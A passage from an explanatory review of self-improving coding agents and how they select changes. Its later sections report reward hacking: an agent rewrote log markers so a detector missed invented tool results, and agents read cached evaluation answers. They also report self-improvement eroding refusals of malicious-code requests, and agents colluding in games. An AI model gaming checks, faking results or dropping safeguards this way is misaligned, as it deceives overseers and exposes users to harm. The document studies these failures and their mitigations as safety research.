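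All three runs solved some new tasks but failed others that the original agent had solved. Two independently found a bug that had caused 11 of the 41 crashes, in the code that reads the model's tool calls. One of those two ended with no net gain because its other changes cancelled the benefit. The most successful run improved by shortening the text in the model's context and never fixed the bug.

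## How the agent decides which changes to keep

Most systems, including SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, run each new version of the agent on benchmark tasks and use the results to decide which versions to keep, modify again or test further. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls this evaluate-and-select. Results can differ even when the agent hasn't changed. The same harness with the same model solved 27 Terminal-Bench tasks in one test and 30 in another. The agent has to tell real improvements from differences like this one, because whatever it keeps becomes the starting point for its next change.

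### How much of a score is luck

If an agent solves each task with probability $p$, its score on $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of its measured score is 7.1 percentage points on 50 tasks and 3.5 on 200. About a third of scores miss the true rate by more than one standard error, so a score of 42% or 58% on 50 tasks would not be unusual.

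Suppose a system tests a parent and its modified child on 50 tasks each and keeps the child if it scores higher. With a parent that solves half of all tasks, the chances are:

| True quality of the child | Chance that it outscores its parent |
|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 27% |
| The same | 46% |
| 5 points better | 66% |

The system would keep more than a quarter of these harmful changes and reject a third of the useful ones. To detect a five-point improvement 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,570 tasks per agent, three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench prices, testing each agent on that many tasks would cost around $9,000.

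Picking the best of many versions adds another bias. If 80 agents all have a true success rate of 50%, the highest score among them will average about 67% when each is tested on 50 tasks, and about 59% with 200 tasks. The winner would still average about 50% on new tasks.

These calculations treat every result as independent, but versions of one agent usually solve many of the same tasks, so luck matters less when they all take the same test. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its strongest candidates on 200 SWE-bench tasks instead of 60. But repeating a test only removes luck. If a change really helps on the 50 tasks in a test but is useless on all others, the agent will still score well each time the test is repeated.

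### Testing against a frozen copy

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one on held-out tasks under matched conditions. They also recommend reporting regressions and costs along with the gains. Regressions matter because a net gain of two tasks could mean that an update fixed eight and broke six.

Published gains can shrink a lot under these conditions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, took an existing method in which a model reads an agent's failures and revises its harness over several rounds. They compared it with simpler ways to spend the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were:

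| Use of the budget | Solved, with no tests to guide the agent | Solved in at least one attempt, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One shared harness, revised over five rounds | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness for each task, revised after each attempt | 71.8% | 85.6% |

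Revising the shared harness did worse than trying each task five times. To see whether the revised harness would help on new tasks, the researchers then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The starting harness and the revised one both averaged 63.2% on the final test. However, a small gain could easily go undetected on 34 tasks, and the search may have discarded its best harness because it had only 10 tasks for choosing between versions.

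Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little to gain from a better harness, since a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that the models can solve. They found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover. Scores depend on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could revise its harness during a game and 43.3 when it could only refine its play. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. But each harness served a single game, so these gains come from adapting to one long task and may not carry over to others.

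Other studies apply parts of this remedy. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified for its search and the other 450 for evaluation, which brings the standard error down to about 2.4 points. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) repeats the first stage of one search three times, because two searches from the same start can produce different results. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which compares how well different models improve a harness, gives each model the same limits of 20 iterations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, but runs each experiment only once.

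### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

A score on today's tasks may also be the wrong thing to select for. If the agent is going to modify itself many more times, what matters is how good its later versions become, and a mediocre agent with a reliable editing tool might have better descendants than the current leader. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define its clade metaproductivity as

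$$\text{CMP}(T, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,\, a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the current family tree of agents, $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, and $C(T_B, a)$ contains agent $a$ and all its descendants in that tree. $U(a')$ is the true success rate of agent $a'$. The value is thus the expected quality of the best agent that will come from $a$, counting $a$ itself. (The formula assumes that the system can identify the best agent at the end.)

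The researchers prove that a system with access to the true value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs costs nothing, and that every modification uses up one unit of budget. A real system doesn't know the true value, since it depends on agents that don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the clade's results so far:

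$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose two agents have each attempted 20 tasks. Agent A solved 12, but its two children solved only 8 and 7 of their own 20. Agent B solved 9, and its children solved 12 and 13. A's own score is higher, at 60% to 45%, but B's clade (B and its children together) solved 57% of its tasks and A's solved 45%, so the system will more likely modify B next. Each clade figure also uses 60 results instead of 20, which makes it less noisy.

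The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to modify. For each agent, it draws a random number from a range of plausible success rates for the agent's clade (the agent and its descendants), and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide if the clade has few results and narrow if it has many, so a promising but little-tested lineage still gets chances. The system separately chooses which agent to test on each task in a similar way, but it uses each agent's own results, so it soon stops testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This rule allows about 55 agents with 800 tests, whereas testing each agent 60 times would cover only 13.

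The researchers used finished searches to measure how well each system's guide had predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate, 0.44 for SICA's guide and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.63, 0.27 and 0.38. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the clade estimate's correlation falls to 0.51 on SWE-bench, against 0.44 for SICA's guide, but rises to 0.87 on Polyglot.

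All three systems then searched from the same starting agent, which solved 40.0% of the SWE-bench problems and 20.3% of Polyglot, with up to 800 tests each:

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 problems) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

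The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two problems. The time savings are much larger, and come partly from better choices and partly from running tests and modifications in parallel.

A longer search with 8,000 tests raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tried the final agent on the 207 SWE-bench Lite problems that do not appear in Verified. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. The gain was 5.3 points on these unseen problems and 8.2 points on Verified, so most of the improvement carried over. With the same model, the hand-built harness SWE-agent solved one problem fewer than the final agent.

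### The Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing lineages

By the end of such a search, the archive holds thousands of trajectories, but each modification usually starts from a single failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing which agent to modify and change the evidence that the agent works from. They use three kinds of edit:

- Clonal mutation is the usual method, in which the agent reads one of its failed attempts and changes its code.
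- Reaction-norm mutation shows the agent its attempts at two different tasks and tells it to look for a weakness that affects both.
- Cross-lineage hybridization shows it another lineage's attempt at a task that it failed. The agent adapts the useful behaviour to its own code and does not copy the other agent's files.

If two agents tried the same Django bug and only one found the right test script, the other can see exactly where their attempts differed. To create more of these overlaps, the system picks its next test by favouring tasks that some agent has already failed. As a result, recently tested agents may face harder tasks and look worse than they are.

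The paper explains the advantage with a simple model in which the harness has many features and some are faulty. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

$$p_{\text{fix}} = s \cdot \Pr[\text{the suspected feature is faulty}]$$

where $s$ is the chance of a successful repair once the agent has found a real fault. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features and one is faulty. A guess is right 10% of the time. If a comparison with a successful attempt clears five of the ten, a guess is right 20% of the time. The proof that comparisons help assumes that they are sound. In practice the other agent may have succeeded for an unrelated reason, and the comparison could then clear the feature that is actually broken.

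On Polyglot, the search raised the score of the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that it does not depend on the model it was developed with. But both scores come from short programming exercises, and a harness that does well on them may not be much use in a large repository.

### Self-Harness: regression tests as a gate

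The Gödel-style systems keep many versions and choose among them. A simpler approach is to maintain one harness and admit an edit only if it breaks nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, do this with regression tests, which check whether a change has damaged something that used to work. (They are not the team behind the Darwin Gödel Machine or ACE.) Each round has five steps:

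1. The agent attempts a first set of tasks with its current harness.
2. The system groups the failures by the reason the test gave, the behaviour behind it, and how far that behaviour caused the failure.
3. The same model proposes several small edits. It ties each to one kind of failure and records the expected effect and the risks.
4. The system tests each edit on the first set and on a second set, whose trajectories the model never sees.
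5. It merges the edits that pass into the next version of the harness.

If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the number of tasks solved in the two sets, an edit passes when

$$\Delta_1 \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_2 \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) > 0$$

An edit that solves five more tasks in one set and one fewer in the other fails, although the total has gone up.

The researchers ran this with three models on subsets of three benchmarks. The overall success rates before and after were:

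| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

The accepted edits were specific to each model. Qwen3.5, for example, had written a script it needed, then deleted it after several failed attempts to correct it. After a failed tool call, its new harness adds a reminder that the missing file has to exist at the end. MiniMax's harness now interrupts the model after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself.

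In all nine combinations, the final harness scored higher on both sets of tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule rejects any edit that lowers either score. The researchers call the second set held-out, but the rule uses it to choose edits, so it is not an independent test. The larger gains are too big to be luck. The smallest gain, for GLM-5 on the second set of SWE-bench problems, was one extra success in 66 attempts.

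The rule also lets some useless edits through. On SWE-bench, the two sets had 67 and 33 problems, and the agent attempted each problem twice. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, an edit with no effect would pass about 28% of the time. That is better than the 46% for a simple comparison of scores, but in a round with four useless proposals, at least one would pass almost three-quarters of the time. The system also tests each edit separately but doesn't test the merged edits until the start of the next round, when it has no rule for undoing a merge that made things worse.

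### ELITE: choosing without task scores

In ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a system by Ren and colleagues, a model decides which changes to keep by reading the code, without using scores. In each of ten generations, the model studies the current agent's source code, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one as a separate version of that agent. Simple scripts discard any version that doesn't run properly. The model then compares the rest, works out which of their mechanisms complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and writes one new version that combines the compatible ones. More scripts check the new version, and if it fails, the system keeps the current agent.

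In one generation, for example, one version of the shell tool reported each command's exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded, but timed out on long output. Another version could read 100,000 lines of output but gave no exit code. The combined tool did both, whereas a system that had to pick one version would have lost the other's improvement.

The researchers compared ELITE with the two score-driven systems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for everything. The other two used 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. ELITE never saw any results from those problems. The final agents then took all three tests:

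| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 problems) | SWE-bench Verified (50) | Polyglot (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the highest-scoring version instead of combining | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

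The evolved agents' figures are averages over three searches, except for the variant that keeps the highest-scoring version, which ran once. ELITE's search took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, the Darwin Gödel Machine's took 43.2 hours and cost $45, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's took 15.7 hours and cost $30. The budgets were not matched, but most of the difference comes from the roughly 800 task attempts that each of the other two systems needed.

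ELITE finished one or two problems behind its rivals on SWE-bench Pro, but it improved on the other two benchmarks while its rivals barely changed. The rivals seem to have overfit to the 60 SWE-bench Pro problems used in their searches. Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, without having seen any SWE-bench Pro results. The starting agent may have had flaws that mattered most on that benchmark. The ELITE variant that keeps the highest-scoring version is a closer comparison, because it starts from the same kind of proposals. It chose by results on 30 of the 60 SWE-bench Pro problems and scored highest of all on that benchmark, but did worse than ordinary ELITE on the other two.

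With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against 50.0% and 48.3%. Judging code by reading it presumably depends a lot on how well the model understands code.

### Why ELITE needs its validity checks

Without the scripts, ELITE finished with lower scores than its starting agent on all three benchmarks. The scripts are basic. They check that a version has changed something, that its code compiles and loads, that its tools load, and that it edited only permitted files. For the combined version, they also run a few prepared scenarios to check that each tool call gets its result, messages arrive in the right order, and the agent stops when it should.

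The paper does not trace the collapse to a particular check, but the design suggests a cause. A score-driven system soon stops choosing an agent that can no longer call its tools, because that agent solves nothing. ELITE has no scores that would reveal the damage and no archive of earlier versions to return to, so a broken version becomes the parent of every later one and has to repair itself with broken tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress for similar reasons when run without its archive.

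One bad edit can do severe damage. In the first successful generation of one search, six of the seven separate versions solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the Pro problems, and the seventh solved 3.3%. The final check in that search rejected two of seven combined versions, one for handling tool calls in the wrong order and one for exceeding a limit on calls. The earlier check was less accurate, since six of its seven rejections were false alarms, so the final check may well be the more important of the two.

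A version can pass the checks and still score worse than the one before it. Two of the five updates that ELITE accepted in this search lowered its score, and nothing in the loop could detect these drops.

### When a change fools the test

A change can also raise the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The best-known case in this field comes from an appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without calling the tool. In one case it wrote that six Django tests had passed when it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of solving this problem.

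To detect false claims, their harness added markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 1 for avoiding such imitations and up to 2 if they also used tools in every call to the model. During self-modification, the agents could not see the functions that checked for imitations.

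Over 150 iterations, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67 because its lineage had learned to recognise and remove invented tool results. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by replacing the markers with a different record format, despite instructions not to change them. The check could no longer find any imitated markers, but the model was still inventing tool results.

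The edit looks like an ordinary clean-up, with a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. The model need not have meant to deceive anyone. If enough versions change the logging for whatever reason, a search that rewards high scores will keep the one that happens to stop the detector from finding anything. The researchers saw more hacking when the agents could read the check, so hiding it helped, but it did not prevent this case.

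*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early self-improvement runs without a sandbox, in which agents searched their folders, opened cached results from previous evaluations and returned the expected answer word for word. The researchers caught this because the agents passed a faulty test case that was impossible to pass honestly. In another case, a rewording raised the score that a language model gave the agent's work, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

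Answers can also end up in the harness. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a soft form of reward hacking in which the search wrote hints about its own tasks into the harness. If one of the tasks were the username bug in Django, a hint might read "for problems with usernames, start in `validators.py`". The test is unchanged and each hint could pass for useful advice, but the harness now contains part of the answer.

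Held-out tasks expose hints of this kind because the hints are useless on new problems. But held-out tasks can miss shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark, as *Bad Genius* (2026) points out. If a benchmark usually places the supporting evidence in one type of document, a harness that always searches that type first will do well on the held-out tasks too, and only tasks from a different source would reveal the shortcut.

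Selecting changes by score does not always make an agent more prone to cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested versions of one agent on writing fast code for graphics processors, a kind of task not used to select them. The starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, a later version in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. A human-designed agent also cheated in 39%. The rates are uncertain because there were so few cases, and the paper does not identify which changes were responsible for the decline.

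### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Some protections against cheating are simple. *Harmony Harness* copies the evaluator, task definitions and tests before every edit and restores them afterwards, which undoes any changes to them. It also runs evaluations without network access and never puts the solutions to held-out tasks in the agent's environment. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* adds the grading tests only after the agent has finished, then scans the trajectories for suspicious behaviour and has other agents check whatever the scan flags. It found no confirmed cheating.

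In the tool-use experiment, the agent edited its own code, which produced the records that the evaluator used. Restoring the evaluator's files would not have prevented this, because the agent hadn't changed them. An evaluator is therefore protected only if the agent can't alter its evidence either. In that experiment, the sandbox could have logged each command as it ran, outside the agent's code, and the evaluator could have checked the model's output against that log.

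Preventing the agent from editing its evaluator also preserves the evaluator's faults, such as the broken tests that OpenAI found in both SWE-bench sets. But an agent that can correct the tests can also make them easier.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. The search runs in epochs, and the objective can change only between them, so all the agents in an epoch face the same standard. Where correct answers exist, the evolving evaluator supplements them but does not replace them. The resulting coding agents outperformed a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on both coding benchmarks. The method also works for writing papers and proofs, where no fixed benchmark can score the result directly.

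This prevents an agent from changing the standard in the middle of a comparison, but agents and evaluators could still drift together over several epochs. If both came to favour long patches, scores would rise without the software improving. One safeguard would be to test every new evaluator on a protected set of solutions whose quality is already known. The set would include solutions that look convincing but are wrong, along with tasks that nobody can pass honestly. Someone outside the loop would have to maintain it, and could also approve the agent's changes, as people do in many products. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further and giving the system a part that it cannot modify, which can evaluate the rest and stop it.

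## How safe behaviour can erode as an agent learns from itself

Most of the gates in the previous section check whether an agent still solves its tasks. SWE-bench contains only legitimate requests, so an agent that stopped refusing to write malware would keep its score, and a gate based on that score would let the change through. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selecting for task success doesn't protect refusals, caution or honesty if the tasks never call for them, and may weaken them if they make tasks harder to solve.

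### Reward hacking within one context window

This concern predates most of the agents described here. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which a model's weights stay the same but feedback on its outputs leads it to pursue a score in unintended ways. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. After each failed attempt, they showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect, and let it try again with the earlier attempts still in its context.

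In one task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of the runs with reflection. For the three other models, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%. Since cheating was the only way to succeed, these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would cheat in ordinary work. But they show that repeated attempts can bring out behaviour that a single-attempt test would miss. These models kept no memory after a run ended, but a self-modifying agent could save the trick as a lesson.

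### Misevolution and its four pathways

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for unintended harmful change caused by an agent's self-improvement. They looked for it in the agent's memory, model weights, tools and workflow.

The most important memory result for coding agents comes from SE-Agent, which summarises its past attempts into strategies for later ones. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it worked through 50 SWE-bench Verified problems for three rounds. The researchers then gave its summaries to the model and tested it on RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code. The model refused 99.4% of these requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter of the responses presumably contained useless or incomplete code. SE-Agent's success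 rate on 50 SWE-bench problems also rose, from 46% to 60%, so a check based only on coding performance would have approved the new memory.

The summaries may not fully explain the drop. In the second test, the prompt also encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues did not test that wording with an empty or irrelevant memory, so the drop could come from the lessons, the encouragement, or the presence of a long text about finishing coding jobs.

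They also tested seven models on 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included six made-up past interactions, three successful and three failed, followed by a new request. In one case, refunds had earned the best ratings, and the agent issued a refund when a customer asked about the exchange policy. In one run, unsafe responses ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the memories, none of the responses were unsafe.

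This kind of change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth, then worsened sharply. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers checked its behaviour with only ten test questions at a time, so it is hard to tell how typical such a jump is.

The evidence on honesty is weaker. In 30 tasks that required a broken tool, Qwen3-Coder invented a result 63.3% of the time without stored plans from earlier tasks and 73.3% of the time with them. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 60% to 70%, and each model's increase amounts to three tasks.

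Absolute Zero is a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and updates its weights by training on its attempts to solve them. In four models trained this way, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The smaller of the two coding models refused 31.3% of RedCode-Gen requests before the training and 0.6% afterwards, even though the problems it had set itself contained nothing harmful. Its share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with Absolute Zero, and to 52.3% when it was instead given ordinary fine-tuning on its correct solutions.

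In one experiment on tool reuse, agents running on eight models received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but needed more care. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. In nearly half of these unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. In a separate example, an agent had a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It reused the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it does not show that reuse made them less safe.

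The researchers also hid malicious code in open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the 371 projects. This shows that the agents inspected outside code poorly, but not that learning eroded their safe behaviour, because they had not learned anything beforehand that could have made them worse at it.

AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, started with an agent that answered in a single step. After 20 rounds on short programming problems, the agent made three independent attempts and then picked one. The agent's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of malicious requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, even when it was more harmful.

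This drop could occur without the model becoming any more willing to help. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, independently of the others, it refuses on all three only 4.8% of the time. A selection step that always prefers code to a refusal would therefore bring the refusal rate close to the 5.6% observed. This is only a rough estimate, because attempts at the same request are not really independent.

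### How much the mitigations restored

Shao and colleagues tried a short round of safety training on the model's weights, a note telling the agent to treat its memories only as references, and a safety instruction for the step that picks an answer.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
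| Memory (SE-Agent) | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (invented cases) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The note about memory recovered 12.5 of the 45 points that SE-Agent had lost and did not make it worse at coding, since it still solved 60% of the SWE-bench problems. For projects with hidden malicious code, an instruction to start by checking their safety raised the best model's refusals from 7.3% to 69.0%. All the projects in that test were malicious, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the agent would now refuse.

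The researchers also recommend running safety tests on every self-modified component before it goes live. This could have caught the drop in SE-Agent's refusals, but they did not try it.

### Whether past successes are to blame

Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience and repeat whatever succeeded without checking whether it suits the current situation. The invented cases support this fairly well, because adding the memories was enough to change the answers. In one case, the memories recorded low ratings for sending patients to hospital. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises. Claude 4 Sonnet told the user to call an ambulance and explained that the emergency outweighed the past ratings.

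The explanation is less convincing for SE-Agent, whose past successes were bug fixes and contained no example of writing malware. The partial success of the note about memory is also inconclusive, because the researchers combined the note with a reminder about safe code, which might have helped by itself. They also suggest that safety training is shallow and wears off easily. That fits the results on weights better, while the workflow result may have occurred without any change to the model. A single cause for all four pathways seems unlikely.

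Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of past success more directly in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They use "alignment tipping" for the point at which feedback from experience overrides habits a model learned in training. In one experiment, a model could answer mathematics problems directly, which deducted 0.2 units from its score, or use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool on an easy problem that the model can solve anyway therefore lowers its score by 0.5 units. On a hard problem, the tool raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

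In each of five rounds, the model worked on easy problems, and its record of choices and rewards stayed in the context window. The researchers then tested it on hard ones:

| Model | Used the tool on hard problems | Solved hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
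| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The two additional kinds of training had encouraged the model to use the tool, but after five rounds it did no better than the version without them. A coding agent might similarly stop running the full test suite after twenty trivial fixes, then skip it on a change that needed it. Some of the decline could come from the history growing longer. Comparing it with an equally long record of hard problems would help to rule this out.

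Han and colleagues also had eight agents play a game in which colluding was rewarded only if enough of them took part. When the threshold was two or four agents, early successes encouraged others to join, and collusion spread over three rounds, even among models trained against it. When the threshold was six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell to nearly zero. In a third experiment, on group bargaining, agents had to push a value up or down according to their role. Untrained agents increasingly abandoned their roles, but those trained to keep to them mostly did so for all six rounds. This is evidence against Han and colleagues' more general claim that current training offers little protection. All three experiments used small models and artificial games, with rewards far clearer than those in most software projects.

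### The same tests on newer models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the Mendel Gödel Machine) repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models. Their laboratory also led the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The table shows the percentage of unsafe outcomes, with the memory figures averaged over the four areas. Arrows show the effect of a safety reminder in the prompt.

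| Model | No memory | Misleading memory | Tool reuse | Malicious projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 40 → 40 | 86.2 → 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 → 32.5 | 24 → 20 | 83.7 → 20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 → 37.5 | 56 → 16 | 95.0 → 2.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20 | 80 → 52.5 | 44 → 32 | 93.3 → 60.3 |
| Grok 4 | 12.5 | 75 → 57.5 | 48 → 32 | 94.4 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 67.5 → 57.5 | 44 (no reminder tested) | 94.1 (no reminder tested) |
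| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12.5 | 75 → 62.5 | 52 → 48 | 82.1 → 65.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 15 | 65 → 65 | 40 → 52 | 88.2 → 86.8 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 20 | 77.5 → 67.5 | 32 → 32 | 88.4 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.5 | 72.5 → 70 | 44 → 36 | 94.1 → 64.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5 | 77.5 → 82.5 | 52 → 44 | 89.0 → 89.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any memory test, so a model can evidently learn to resist this kind of pressure. But without a reminder, it still accepted 86.2% of the malicious projects. Resistance in one part of the agent is therefore weak evidence of resistance in the others.

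The rate of unsafe answers also depended on the subject of the request. With misleading memories, GPT-5.2 answered unsafely in all ten sales cases and all ten service cases, but in none of the finance cases. The reminder fixed all of the sales cases but none of the service cases. Finance was also the safest area for every other model that made mistakes. Shao and colleagues had likewise found lower rates of unsafe behaviour in finance and medicine, and suggested that requests with higher stakes are more likely to trigger a model's safety training.

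The samples are small, with 40 memory cases and 25 pairs of tool tasks, so Kimi K2's apparent decline in tool reuse with the reminder amounts to three tasks. Every model except Claude gave unsafe answers in at least 40% of the sales cases before it had any memory, so memory was not the only cause. For tools, Liu and colleagues report that every model scored zero before it could evolve. For tool reuse, this follows from their definition, since an agent with no stored tools cannot reuse one unsafely.

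The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. But GPT-5.2 was not obviously better than GPT-5 on the memory cases, so newer models are not necessarily safe.

### Coding agents that save unsafe skills

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested agents used for real software work, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the MiniMax-M2.7 model. The tasks ran in disposable containers rather than live repositories. Each sequence alternated nine harmful tasks with nine related harmless ones, and the agent could save skills as it worked. The agent then received three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only its skill library.

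The researchers tried 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, and in all of them the agent saved at least one unsafe skill. In 19 it later retrieved one, and in 15 it caused harm during the harmless tasks at the end. Agents that saved skills also completed more harmless work in 15 of the 21 combinations, so someone choosing a method by usefulness alone could easily have picked a dangerous one. Persistence also means that a planted instruction can remain after the session in which it arrived.

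When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, which suggests that ordinary practice seldom makes these agents dangerous. But when they looked more closely at two combinations, they reported a rate of 16.0% with no harmful tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 1.5% and 16.0% averages can both be right only if those two combinations caused almost all the harm in the harmless condition, so a few designs may be much more prone to becoming harmful this way than the rest.

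The team also built SafeEvolve, which checks each new skill, deletes unsafe steps and retires skills that lead to harm. They compared it with other protections on the agent OpenClaw, using 150 final tasks for each:

| Protection | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
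| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with extra checks on usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |

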